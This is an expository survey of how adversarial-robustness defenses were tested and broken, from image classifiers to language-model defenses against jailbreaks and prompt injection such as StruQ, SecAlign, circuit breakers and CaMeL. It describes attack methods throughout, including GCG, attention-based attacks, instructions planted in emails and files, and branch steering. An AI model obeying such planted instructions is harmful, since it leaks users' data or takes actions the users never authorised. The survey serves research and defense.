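
Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. A version that used slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. Much of the improvement came from ordinary details such as the step rule and the loss. Changing these lowered average robust accuracy across 43 models from 54.8%, under the best version of standard PGD with cross-entropy, to 48.5%.

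RobustBench made these measurements public. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by then, listing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known figure. The guidelines had called for comparing new defenses with what older ones actually achieve, not with their designers' original claims, and RobustBench lets anyone look up those results.

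Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense. They did not claim that passing it was enough.

### Testing the attack

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. The 2019 guidelines had suggested trying new attacks on models that someone had broken on purpose. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a standard procedure, with Tramèr and Carlini as co-authors. They call it a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. For each picture, it works like this:

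1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Make random altered copies of the picture. Most have changes well inside the budget, and at least one has changes right at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original and the slightly altered copies, and a different label to the copies at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Each copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and gets a different label. Run the designers' own attack and see whether it finds one.

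An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack had attempts, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the original attacks on thirteen published defenses could find a planted adversarial example, and the attacks on eleven of them failed. Two of the eleven defenses had not yet been broken. For one, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because the code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and ran more steps, the attack passed the test completely and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60% to at most 1%. The other was a detector, which its designers had evaluated with an attack that didn't take it into account. A better attack reduced its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

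The test also missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the designers used a sound attack incorrectly, moving inputs away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test couldn't detect this because its specially built classifier always starts out right. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be useful.

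Eleven of the thirteen defenses were already known to be broken, so the high failure rate was expected. Nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed, though, which suggests the test doesn't fail everything. The other four failed the test even though they had broken a defense, probably because even stronger attacks exist. The test also needs adapting for networks that don't end in an ordinary linear layer.

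### How many designers attacked their own defenses

The three large studies of broken defenses give a rough measure of how practice changed. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in the 2017 study to a third in the 2018 study and nearly all in their own. "Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, because Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts three exceptions among the thirteen defenses in that study.

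| Study | Defenses | Designers had tried an adaptive attack | Code available | Broken, at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Almost none | 3 | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 | A third | 4 | 7 |
| 2020 | 13 | 10 | 13, some only on request | 13 |

Designers clearly changed their practice, but how much the 2019 guidelines contributed is less clear. Adaptive testing was already becoming more common before the guidelines appeared, and one of the thirteen defenses in the last study dates from 2018. Seven more date from 2019, so their designers may have done much of the work before reading the guidelines. The 2018 study, which embarrassed several prominent teams, may have had just as much influence.

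The figures in the last column don't improve, though the samples aren't comparable because the attackers chose them in different ways. Still, if adaptive testing by designers had worked well, the reported figures for at least a few of the ten defenses tested this way should have held up under attack.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that defense designers often took an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, ran it without adapting it to their own defense, and called it adaptive. They thought attack researchers were partly to blame. Earlier papers had shown only the final attack, not the failed attempts and guesses that led to it, so readers could copy the attack but not learn how to design one. Their own paper therefore describes each break from the first reading of the defense onwards.

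### Carlini's explanation

All thirteen defenses broke, though Carlini had expected to find clear improvement over the previous two years. Many broke because they made gradient descent difficult, just as the 2018 defenses had. It worried him most that their designers knew about this mistake and argued at length that they hadn't made it. He gives three reasons why bad tests kept getting published.

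The first explanation is that testing a defense is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning, who don't easily adopt a security mindset. This can't be the only reason, because Goodfellow and Kurakin had plenty of experience with attacks and still overestimated the robustness of logit pairing.

He also blames a shortage of qualified reviewers. The three main machine learning conferences were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses. If a conference receives 75 flawed papers and each has an independent 3% chance of reaching only reviewers who can't spot the flaw, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%, so even a fairly good review process would accept a broken defense most years.

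The last reason is that designers gain nothing by breaking their own work. A designer who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result that no conference will publish. Carlini thinks people with limited time are unlikely to spend it on an attack that nobody requires and that can only hurt them. He doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly.

He thinks reviewers make this worse by rejecting papers that claim only modest robustness against a limited attacker. Designers then have to claim high accuracy against all attackers. Such claims are almost always wrong, and he would prefer smaller results that are correct.

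If Carlini is right about incentives, better guidelines can have only a limited effect. Honest designers can follow a checklist, but it doesn't reward them for finding flaws in their own defenses. His account is an informed opinion based on the papers whose defenses he broke, and he didn't test it, for example by comparing conferences with different review rules.

### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre by Diallo and Patras. Sabre filters an image before an adversarially trained network labels it. Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

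Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that the 2019 checks would have exposed the problem without anyone reading the code. Diallo and Patras reported 92.66% accuracy for Sabre at a budget of 0.5, which is impossible against an attacker who can turn every picture grey. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD. They also reported about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training in a setting where others get over 90%, which made Sabre look better by comparison. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the checklist and images of the paper and told it which part to look at, it correctly explained the first two of these problems.

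He then broke four successive versions of the code:

1. The designers had tested Sabre with BPDA, but the filter already had a usable gradient, so the approximation only made the attack worse. Carlini removed BPDA and accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10.
2. The designers added a rounding step that their paper hadn't mentioned. They had tried to give it a usable gradient, but the slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere and led the attacker away from adversarial examples. This time Carlini had to add BPDA. The attack then always succeeded on CIFAR-10, though he had trained that model himself because the designers hadn't supplied one.
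3. The next version came with a trained model and rounded its inputs to eight levels. This made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD did nothing and the defense seemed to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while constructing the attack, switched it back on to measure the result, and got 0%. He did this on the day of the release.
4. The last version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

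The last break is the one-character change described earlier, which reduced the defense's accuracy to 5% when he demonstrated it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He doesn't know why the defense's gradients pointed backwards.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They attributed the rise in accuracy under attack to the filter acting more strongly when there is more noise. They also accepted that an adversarial example must exist at a budget of 0.5, but said this didn't guarantee that any attack would find it.

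That last reply essentially describes gradient masking, which their paper said Sabre avoided. The paper had also claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, so the designers had adopted the guidelines' vocabulary without following the practice it describes. According to Carlini, the same conference had accepted another defense with a flawed evaluation the year before. These cases show that reviewers at a leading conference could still miss results listed as impossible in the checklist, though two papers are too few to show how most defenses are tested.

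### An attack that broke the rules

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented better evidence for its defense. The released model scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Changing a plain grey image to make the model more confident in some class could also produce an image that people recognized as that class. Adversarially trained models often behave like this, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan took it as a side effect of robustness.

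In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) presented the first version of the break described earlier. They applied the unit test to the original evaluation, which passed only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they averaged over the defense's random noise.

The rule for combining layers caused the rest of the trouble. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and keeps only the third-highest result for each class. This stops any one layer from deciding the answer, but it probably also leaves an attacker with a gradient that depends on only a few scores and jumps when their order changes. The recognizable pictures were real but misleading, because a model can produce them without being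 robust.

Zhang and colleagues initially reported that their attack cut accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that their code had changed pixel values by more than the allowed 8/255. One of his examples reached 83/255, and the largest changes reached 160/255. An attacker who can change every value by 128/255 can turn any picture grey, so the most extreme examples were worthless as evidence.

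The attackers fixed the error and thanked Fort for finding it. With the budget enforced, accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort says the defense keeps non-trivial robustness when attackers respect the budget. That is fair for CIFAR-100, where an undefended model would score close to zero. Still, the defense lost most of its claimed robustness on both datasets, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was less than a third of the original 48%.

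Fort also found that attacks within the budget often changed pictures in ways that make sense to people. If an altered picture of a cat looks a little like a dog, the model may not be entirely wrong to label it a dog. The human study described earlier partly supports this, because a little over a quarter of the pictures that fooled its best model no longer clearly showed the original object.

The 2019 guidelines tell attackers to stay within the defense's threat model, but none of the 25 items requires them to measure whether they did. The list is almost entirely about attacks that are too weak. An attacker could catch the opposite mistake, changing the input by more than the threat model allows, with one line of code that compares the largest change with ε. In this case the defense's builder, who had the most reason to look, caught it.

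The break also shows the limits of AutoAttack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it as Croce and Hein had recommended, and their robust accuracy estimate on CIFAR-10 was still about 50 percentage points too high. Zhang and colleagues broke the defense using only techniques that were already public, though combining them for this defense took patience.

### Language models

Much of this experience has not carried over to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party plants in data the model reads). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they judged adaptive testing "strictly worse" than it had been in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

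Attack researchers mainly complain that designers test defenses against fixed lists of prompts that once worked on older models. A designer who also trains on similar prompts can block the whole list and learn almost nothing about how the defense handles new ones. Other designers run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense, often with too little computing power. The gradient-based attack GCG, for example, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of about 20 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads). People writing prompts by hand often do better.

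The comparison with a decade ago is hard to accept literally. Almost nobody tested image defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, so practice could hardly have become worse since then. Nasr and colleagues don't count how many designers of language-model defenses tried an adaptive attack, and the designers of at least one of the twelve defenses had tried simple ones.

Mistakes are now harder to correct, which is a better reason for concern. Someone who doubted an image defense could start with PGD, a fairly reliable attack that takes little compute, and check the model's answer against a known label. Nobody has an equally dependable test for language models, as Carlini warned in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

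Some of the 2019 checks still work on text. Giving an attack more attempts should eventually stop helping, and a prompt should count as blocked only if it fails in every form. But comparing attacks with and without gradients is much less useful. On images, it is a sign of gradient masking if the attack without gradients does better. On text, Nasr and colleagues find gradient attacks so unreliable that they generally recommend other methods, so the same result may reveal nothing about the defense. They advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

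## How attack researchers' trained defenses for language models fared

Several attack researchers later trained language models to resist attacks. David Wagner, who had broken image defenses with Carlini, worked on prompt injection at Berkeley with Sizhe Chen, Chawin Sitawarin and others. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson worked on jailbreaks. They had already published GCG, the gradient attack on language models, with Carlini, Milad Nasr and Zifan Wang.

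### StruQ

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as one piece of text. If an employer asks a model to rate a résumé, the applicant can hide an instruction in the résumé, and the model may follow it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a much older flaw in telephone networks, which used to send control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. People could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into a payphone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, and programmers later separated database commands from data in much the same way.

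StruQ tries to separate instructions from data in a language model:

- A program in front of the model puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections. It marks the borders with reserved tokens that it never lets through from the data. It deletes anything in the data that looks like a border, and repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join up the pieces of another.
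- Further training teaches the model to follow instructions only in the instruction section.

Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they changed only the examples that came with data, adding an instruction from another example to that data. Sometimes they put a fake answer before the added instruction to make the real task look finished. The correct output is always the answer to the real instruction. Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't search for the most harmful addition, so preparing the examples took almost no computation.

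Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, using 208 inputs in which the attacker wanted the model to print a fixed phrase. The most successful hand-written attacks worked 96% of the time on the undefended models, and none worked more than 2% of the time on the defended ones. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. They also attacked their own filter with delimiters that closely resembled the real ones, and succeeded at most 1% of the time.

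Automatic attacks that optimize the planted text for each input did much better against StruQ. One that needs only the model's answers succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. GCG, which needs the model's parameters, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues published these figures and wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure. The designers of thermometer encoding and logit pairing had disclosed less about the weaknesses of their defenses.

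### SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

StruQ's training shows the model the right answer but not the answer it should avoid. *SecAlign* (2024), by Chen, Wagner and four colleagues, uses both. For each input x that contains a planted instruction, there is an answer y_w to the real instruction and an answer y_l to the planted one. Training minimizes

−log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

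- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the original model.
- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.
- β sets how much a given change in these probabilities affects the loss.

The two models are identical at the start of training, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the right answer twice as likely and the planted one 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.38, mostly because the planted answer became less likely.

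SecAlign also stopped almost every GCG attack, largely because of a weakness in GCG. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with a version that ignored the gradients, and the two made nearly the same progress, so the gradients were giving the attacker almost no useful information. Pandya and colleagues then wrote an attack that uses the model's attention, the internal values that determine how much each part of the text influences the output. With full access to the models, the attack succeeded against SecAlign 57% of the time on Llama 3 and 75% on Mistral.

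Their attack could add 25 tokens, compared with 20 in the original tests, and it generally worked better with more tokens. They also assumed, as SecAlign's designers had, that the attacker knows everything the model will read. They admit this is often unrealistic, but because SecAlign's designers assumed it too, the attack counts as a break within the threat model.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found a different problem when they applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks with tools such as email, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. When a model works as an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request,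 and the model sometimes returned an empty answer because it ignored that request.

Meta SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data instead. In one test, this change alone raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues also had the undefended model write both the good and the bad training answers. When GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote them, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 7.7% of the time rather than 1.9%. The researchers think a model that has to imitate another model's style learns less about security.

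The finished 70-billion-parameter model did well against fixed attacks, whose success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on another benchmark. But GCG, an attack with access to the model's parameters, still succeeded 47.1% of the time on a separate set of tasks.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defense against jailbreaks. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. Circuit breakers instead act on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those for ordinary text nearly unchanged. If a user gets the model to start a harmful answer, the changed activations should prevent it from finishing.

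This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of deep security than StruQ is, because it is meant to work without recognizing the attack. It still depends on training having covered every internal route to a harmful answer.

### The study of twelve defenses

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on StruQ, Meta SecAlign, circuit breakers and nine other defenses. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power but usually no access to the parameters. For the seven defenses in the table that need a separate model, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any defense, 30% of fixed attacks and 100% of adaptive attacks on that model succeeded.

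| Defense | Approach | What the attacker saw | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | Answers and probabilities | At most 2% (designers' figure) | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Answers | 5% | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Answers and probabilities | Not reported | 100% |
| RPO | Optimized safety prompt | Answers and probabilities | Not reported | 98% |
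| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt | Answers | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Answers | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Answers and filter scores | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Answers and filter scores | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Answers and filter scores | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Answers and filter scores | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Second run for comparison | Answers | 0% | 89% |
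| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Answers and probabilities | Not reported | Bypassed in every case |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because they come from different benchmarks and each defense faced whichever attack Nasr and colleagues thought most likely to work. Human competitors beat every defense they tried. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automatic attacker sometimes raised its score without succeeding.

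Sitawarin, who had co-written StruQ, ran the automatic attack that broke Meta SecAlign. Kurakin and Goodfellow had likewise helped attack their own earlier defenses for images. The Meta SecAlign result is more worrying than the GCG figure because the attacker didn't need the model's parameters.

The attack's success also depended on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the same attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues stopped it after 800 queries per task and believe that more queries would have raised these rates.

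All three trained defenses came from teams with attack experience, and all three failed almost completely. The other nine defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested are an imperfect comparison group, because some of their designers also had attack experience. Data Sentinel's designers, for example, had published work on prompt injection attacks the year before. Nasr and colleagues also chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, and left out designs such as CaMeL that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside data.

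### Why fixed attacks were poor training

StruQ's designers had already suggested an explanation for its weakness. Hand-written attacks use the same words whatever the real task is, while optimized attacks fit the task. In 68% of the texts that one automatic attack generated against StruQ, the planted instruction was closely related in meaning to the real one. StruQ's training examples contained instructions taken at random from unrelated tasks, so a model could do well on them by ignoring text that seemed out of place, without learning to ignore every instruction in the data.

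SecAlign's trouble with the last instruction is a clear example of such a shortcut. The model could get a low training loss just by ignoring the end of the text, which nobody intended it to learn.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to one-step adversarial training on images, where networks learned to withstand the weak attack they trained on but few others. They argue that only adversarial training that optimizes the attack inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness. PGD training does this, but StruQ and SecAlign prepared their attacks beforehand, so the attacks did not adapt to the model's remaining weaknesses during training.

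Unlike a network in one-step training, which could weaken the attack by distorting its own gradients, a language model can't weaken text that somebody has already written. Ensemble adversarial training is a closer match because it used examples made on other networks, and stronger attacks weakened it too.

The comparison with circuit breakers is weaker. Circuit breakers are trained against harmful output, not a fixed list of attacks, so narrow examples of attacks can't fully explain why they failed. Nasr and colleagues don't examine which part of the method failed.

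Language-model defenses also lack the perturbation budget that limits the search in PGD training. Pandya and colleagues point out that text has no natural budget, since an attacker may control a whole email or web page. Even a much better search during training will cover only a tiny part of what a real attacker could write.

### Less sophisticated attackers

The trained defenses help against attackers who don't adapt. In the twelve-defense study, fixed attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the undefended Llama model but only 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Adaptive attacks also became a little harder, with a typical successful attack taking 37 queries instead of 14. The extra queries would hardly matter to an attacker who automates them, but they might if each one cost money or risked detection.

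Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested Meta SecAlign independently on agents that carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. They hid hand-written instructions in places such as files and program output, then ran each combination of task and attack with and without the defense:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
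| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Both reductions are far too large to be due to chance. The designers had trained the models on simple requests, such as giving a recipe, so the resistance carried over to a very different kind of work. Nguyen and colleagues also tried simplified versions of two systems that restrict what an agent may do, and neither measurably reduced attacks.

Attack success also fell without any training. In a separate test with five other models, repeatedly telling the agent to follow only the user's request cut it from 58.2% to 14.3%. This was about the same proportional reduction as training achieved for the larger Llama model, although the tests used different tasks. The true rates are probably higher, both with and without the defense, because the language model that judged the attacks missed 24 of 60 cases that people had labelled as successful.

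None of these attacks adapted to the defense. Meta SecAlign is useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, but a company couldn't rely on it to stop a determined one.

### Putting the attack into training

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Meta SecAlign's designers cite the twelve-defense study, say that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and conclude that prompt injection is not solved. They also report that an attack Chen and Wagner had helped develop, which is hidden in images, works against a newer version of Meta SecAlign.

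Their group has since published two stronger defenses. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, use on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers during training and gets feedback on each small piece of them. SecAlign's training only compares whole answers. They tested both methods on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters:

| Test | Meta SecAlign | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|
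| AgentDojo benchmark | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Strong adaptive attack | 94.0% | 9.0% |

The AgentDojo results did not reveal that one defense was much better than the other. The improvement against the adaptive attack is large, but the defense's designers ran that test and used only one attack. SecAlign's results against GCG had looked even better before Pandya and colleagues tried a different attack.

*SecAlign* suggested in 2024 that designers could optimize the planted instructions at every training step. Chen, Peng and colleagues, including Sitawarin and Wagner, did this in *SecPO* (2026). For each batch, one language model proposes several planted instructions per example, and another judges which best fools the model being trained. That model then trains on the strongest ones. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors.

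SecPO follows the advice that Sitawarin and his co-authors gave after breaking the earlier defenses. Few cases in this record connect a break to a new defense so directly, though the general idea came from PGD training and the group had considered it before the break. As in any adversarial training, the search for attacks to train on can miss strong ones. SecPO appeared only in October 2026, so it is too early to count it as held or broken.

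Chen and colleagues also released the attacks they collected, so that others can train on them without repeating the search. They say training on these attacks still gives significant security. But this training doesn't include attacks aimed at the model's own remaining weaknesses, and StruQ and SecAlign had the same limitation.

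## Limiting what a deceived language model can do

Other defenses assume that some text will eventually fool the model, and limit what it can do when that happens. The best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov, Carlini, Tramèr and six colleagues published in 2025. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can build it around a commercial model that only its owner can retrain.

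### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent reads the user's request, calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to do next, so a planted instruction in the result can change that decision. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL develops this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts:

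- The planning model sees the user's request but no outside data. It writes a complete plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The reading model extracts information from outside data such as emails. It has no tools and can only return a value to the program.
- The interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It keeps a record for every value of where the value came from and who may read it.
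- Policies are small Python functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call. They check the values in the call, along with their records, and allow or refuse it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to the address that Bob gave in his last email. The plan might look like this:

```
email = read_last_email("Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which address does Bob give?", email)
budget = open_file("budget")
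send_email(address, budget)
```

Bob's email quotes a message from an attacker, who has hidden two instructions in it. One is to delete the user's files, and the other is to give the attacker's address instead of the one Bob wrote.

1. The planning model writes the four lines before any model reads the email, so the attacker can't add a line to them.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that its text is untrusted. The planning model never sees it.
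3. The reading model reads the text and obeys both instructions as far as it can. It can't delete anything, because it has no tools, but it can return the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. The budget has a record too, which lists only the user's colleagues as permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for emails. The attacker isn't a permitted reader of the budget, so the policy refuses.

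Without the last step, the program would have run as planned and sent the budget to the attacker. CaMeL's designers noticed this gap in Willison's proposal and added the records and policies to close it.

The same policy would also stop the agent if Bob really wanted the budget to go to an accountant at another firm. The interpreter tracks where the address came from but cannot determine whether Bob intended it, so someone has to approve the message or write a looser policy.

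### Independent tests

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks each and tried every combination up to three times, with the policies on and off. Some runs never finished, so the last column counts only completed ones:

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
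|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only a little over half as many tasks. With them off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded, so the policies can't explain most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that a legitimate plan would never contain. In the other 47, the attacker could have misused a call already in the plan, but only three of the 282 runs of these combinations went wrong.

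If the policies made no difference, all five successes would still fall among the runs without policies about 4% of the time. The runs also repeat the same combinations, which further weakens the evidence. This test therefore shows the downside of the policies much more clearly than their benefit.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks with four newer models. CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks with every model, whether the policies were on or off. With policies on, the paper's own system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. That lead may not be stable, because Garby and colleagues cite figures from the same project in which the two systems completed 8 and 7 of 21 tasks.

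Both teams used AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, which newer models often resist without an added defense. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that many of these models were trained on the most common attack text. If an attack doesn't fool the model, the test provides little evidence about a defense that is supposed to work when the model is fooled.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by simulating a complete deception. Whenever a model in their system read a planted instruction, they replaced the model's task with the attacker's text. With policies in place, none of 2,940 attacks succeeded, compared with up to 42% without policies, depending on the model. The researchers expect CaMeL's separation of planning and reading to stop such attacks too, but they didn't test CaMeL this way.

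CaMeL did far worse on *AgentDyn*, a set of 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan along the way. For example, the agent may find an instruction on a shop's website to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model, while GPT-4o without a defense completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the same would be true of an agent that does nothing. Meta SecAlign, the trained defense described earlier, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks against it succeeded.

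The zero follows almost directly from CaMeL's design, because CaMeL has to write its plan before it sees the website. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that cause this problem, but by their count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. The share in everyday work is probably somewhere in between. Both sides also had competing interests. All three teams that tested CaMeL had members who had built a rival system, and Debenedetti and Tramèr had helped create AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL does well.

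### A simplified version for shell commands

The INFUSE tests mentioned earlier included what the benchmark's designers call a CaMeL-style control. Nguyen and colleagues kept one idea from CaMeL, which was to derive a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. A program then checked each command the agent proposed against this policy.

Across five models, the attack success rate changed by −3.5 to +4.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The control also made some agents less useful. Under attack, for example, GPT-4o-mini completed 31.5% of its tasks with the control and 54.0% without it.

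This doesn't show that the full system would fail. In the simplified version, one model read the planted text and chose the next command, so an attacker could influence every command that the policy allowed. CaMeL's separate planning model prevents this, and it seems to have provided most of the protection in the banking test. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own version. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because a generic substitute would have replaced the core of the defense.

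Shell commands are also hard to check. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rule against opening a certain file is useless if the agent is allowed to run a short Python program that opens it. The result is still a useful warning to developers who want to borrow CaMeL's policies without the rest of the design. It is unclear how well the full design would work for agents that use a shell.

### False data and obedient agents

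An attacker who can't change the plan can still supply false data for it. If the user wants a summary of meeting notes, an instruction planted in the notes can make the model that reads them write a false summary. The agent then sends it to the right person without violating any policy.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them by having the planning model write branches for several things that might appear on the screen. An attacker can then use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch that is part of the plan but dangerous in that situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits on what each branch may do. The paper reports stopping all 1,259 attacks within its threat model, but another 53 attacks in the same benchmarks fell outside it.

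Some users ask the agent to obey a document, as in a banking task that tells it to read a file and follow the instructions exactly. With the policies off, the planning model wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could again choose which tools the agent called. Two of the five successful attacks in the table worked this way.

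CaMeL's designers place at least one case of this kind, a payment that follows instructions in a document, outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues' system handles such payments by letting the planning model decide in advance to trust a particular value. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of the 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both when the attacker had replaced a bill with a fake payment request. Removing the planner's permission to trust the file blocks the attack but makes the legitimate task impossible, because records of where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a false one when both arrive in the same file.

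Using several agents creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues including Shumailov (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. The first fetched information about job applicants from a database. The second summarized it and asked the third to send the summary to a colleague. The third treated this whole request as coming from a trusted user, so an instruction hidden in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

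Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new version.

### Writing the policies and trusting the interpreter

A policy has to be strict enough to stop theft and loose enough to let people work, and someone has to write one for each tool that could do harm. Tallam and Miller warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Asking users to approve every doubtful action doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

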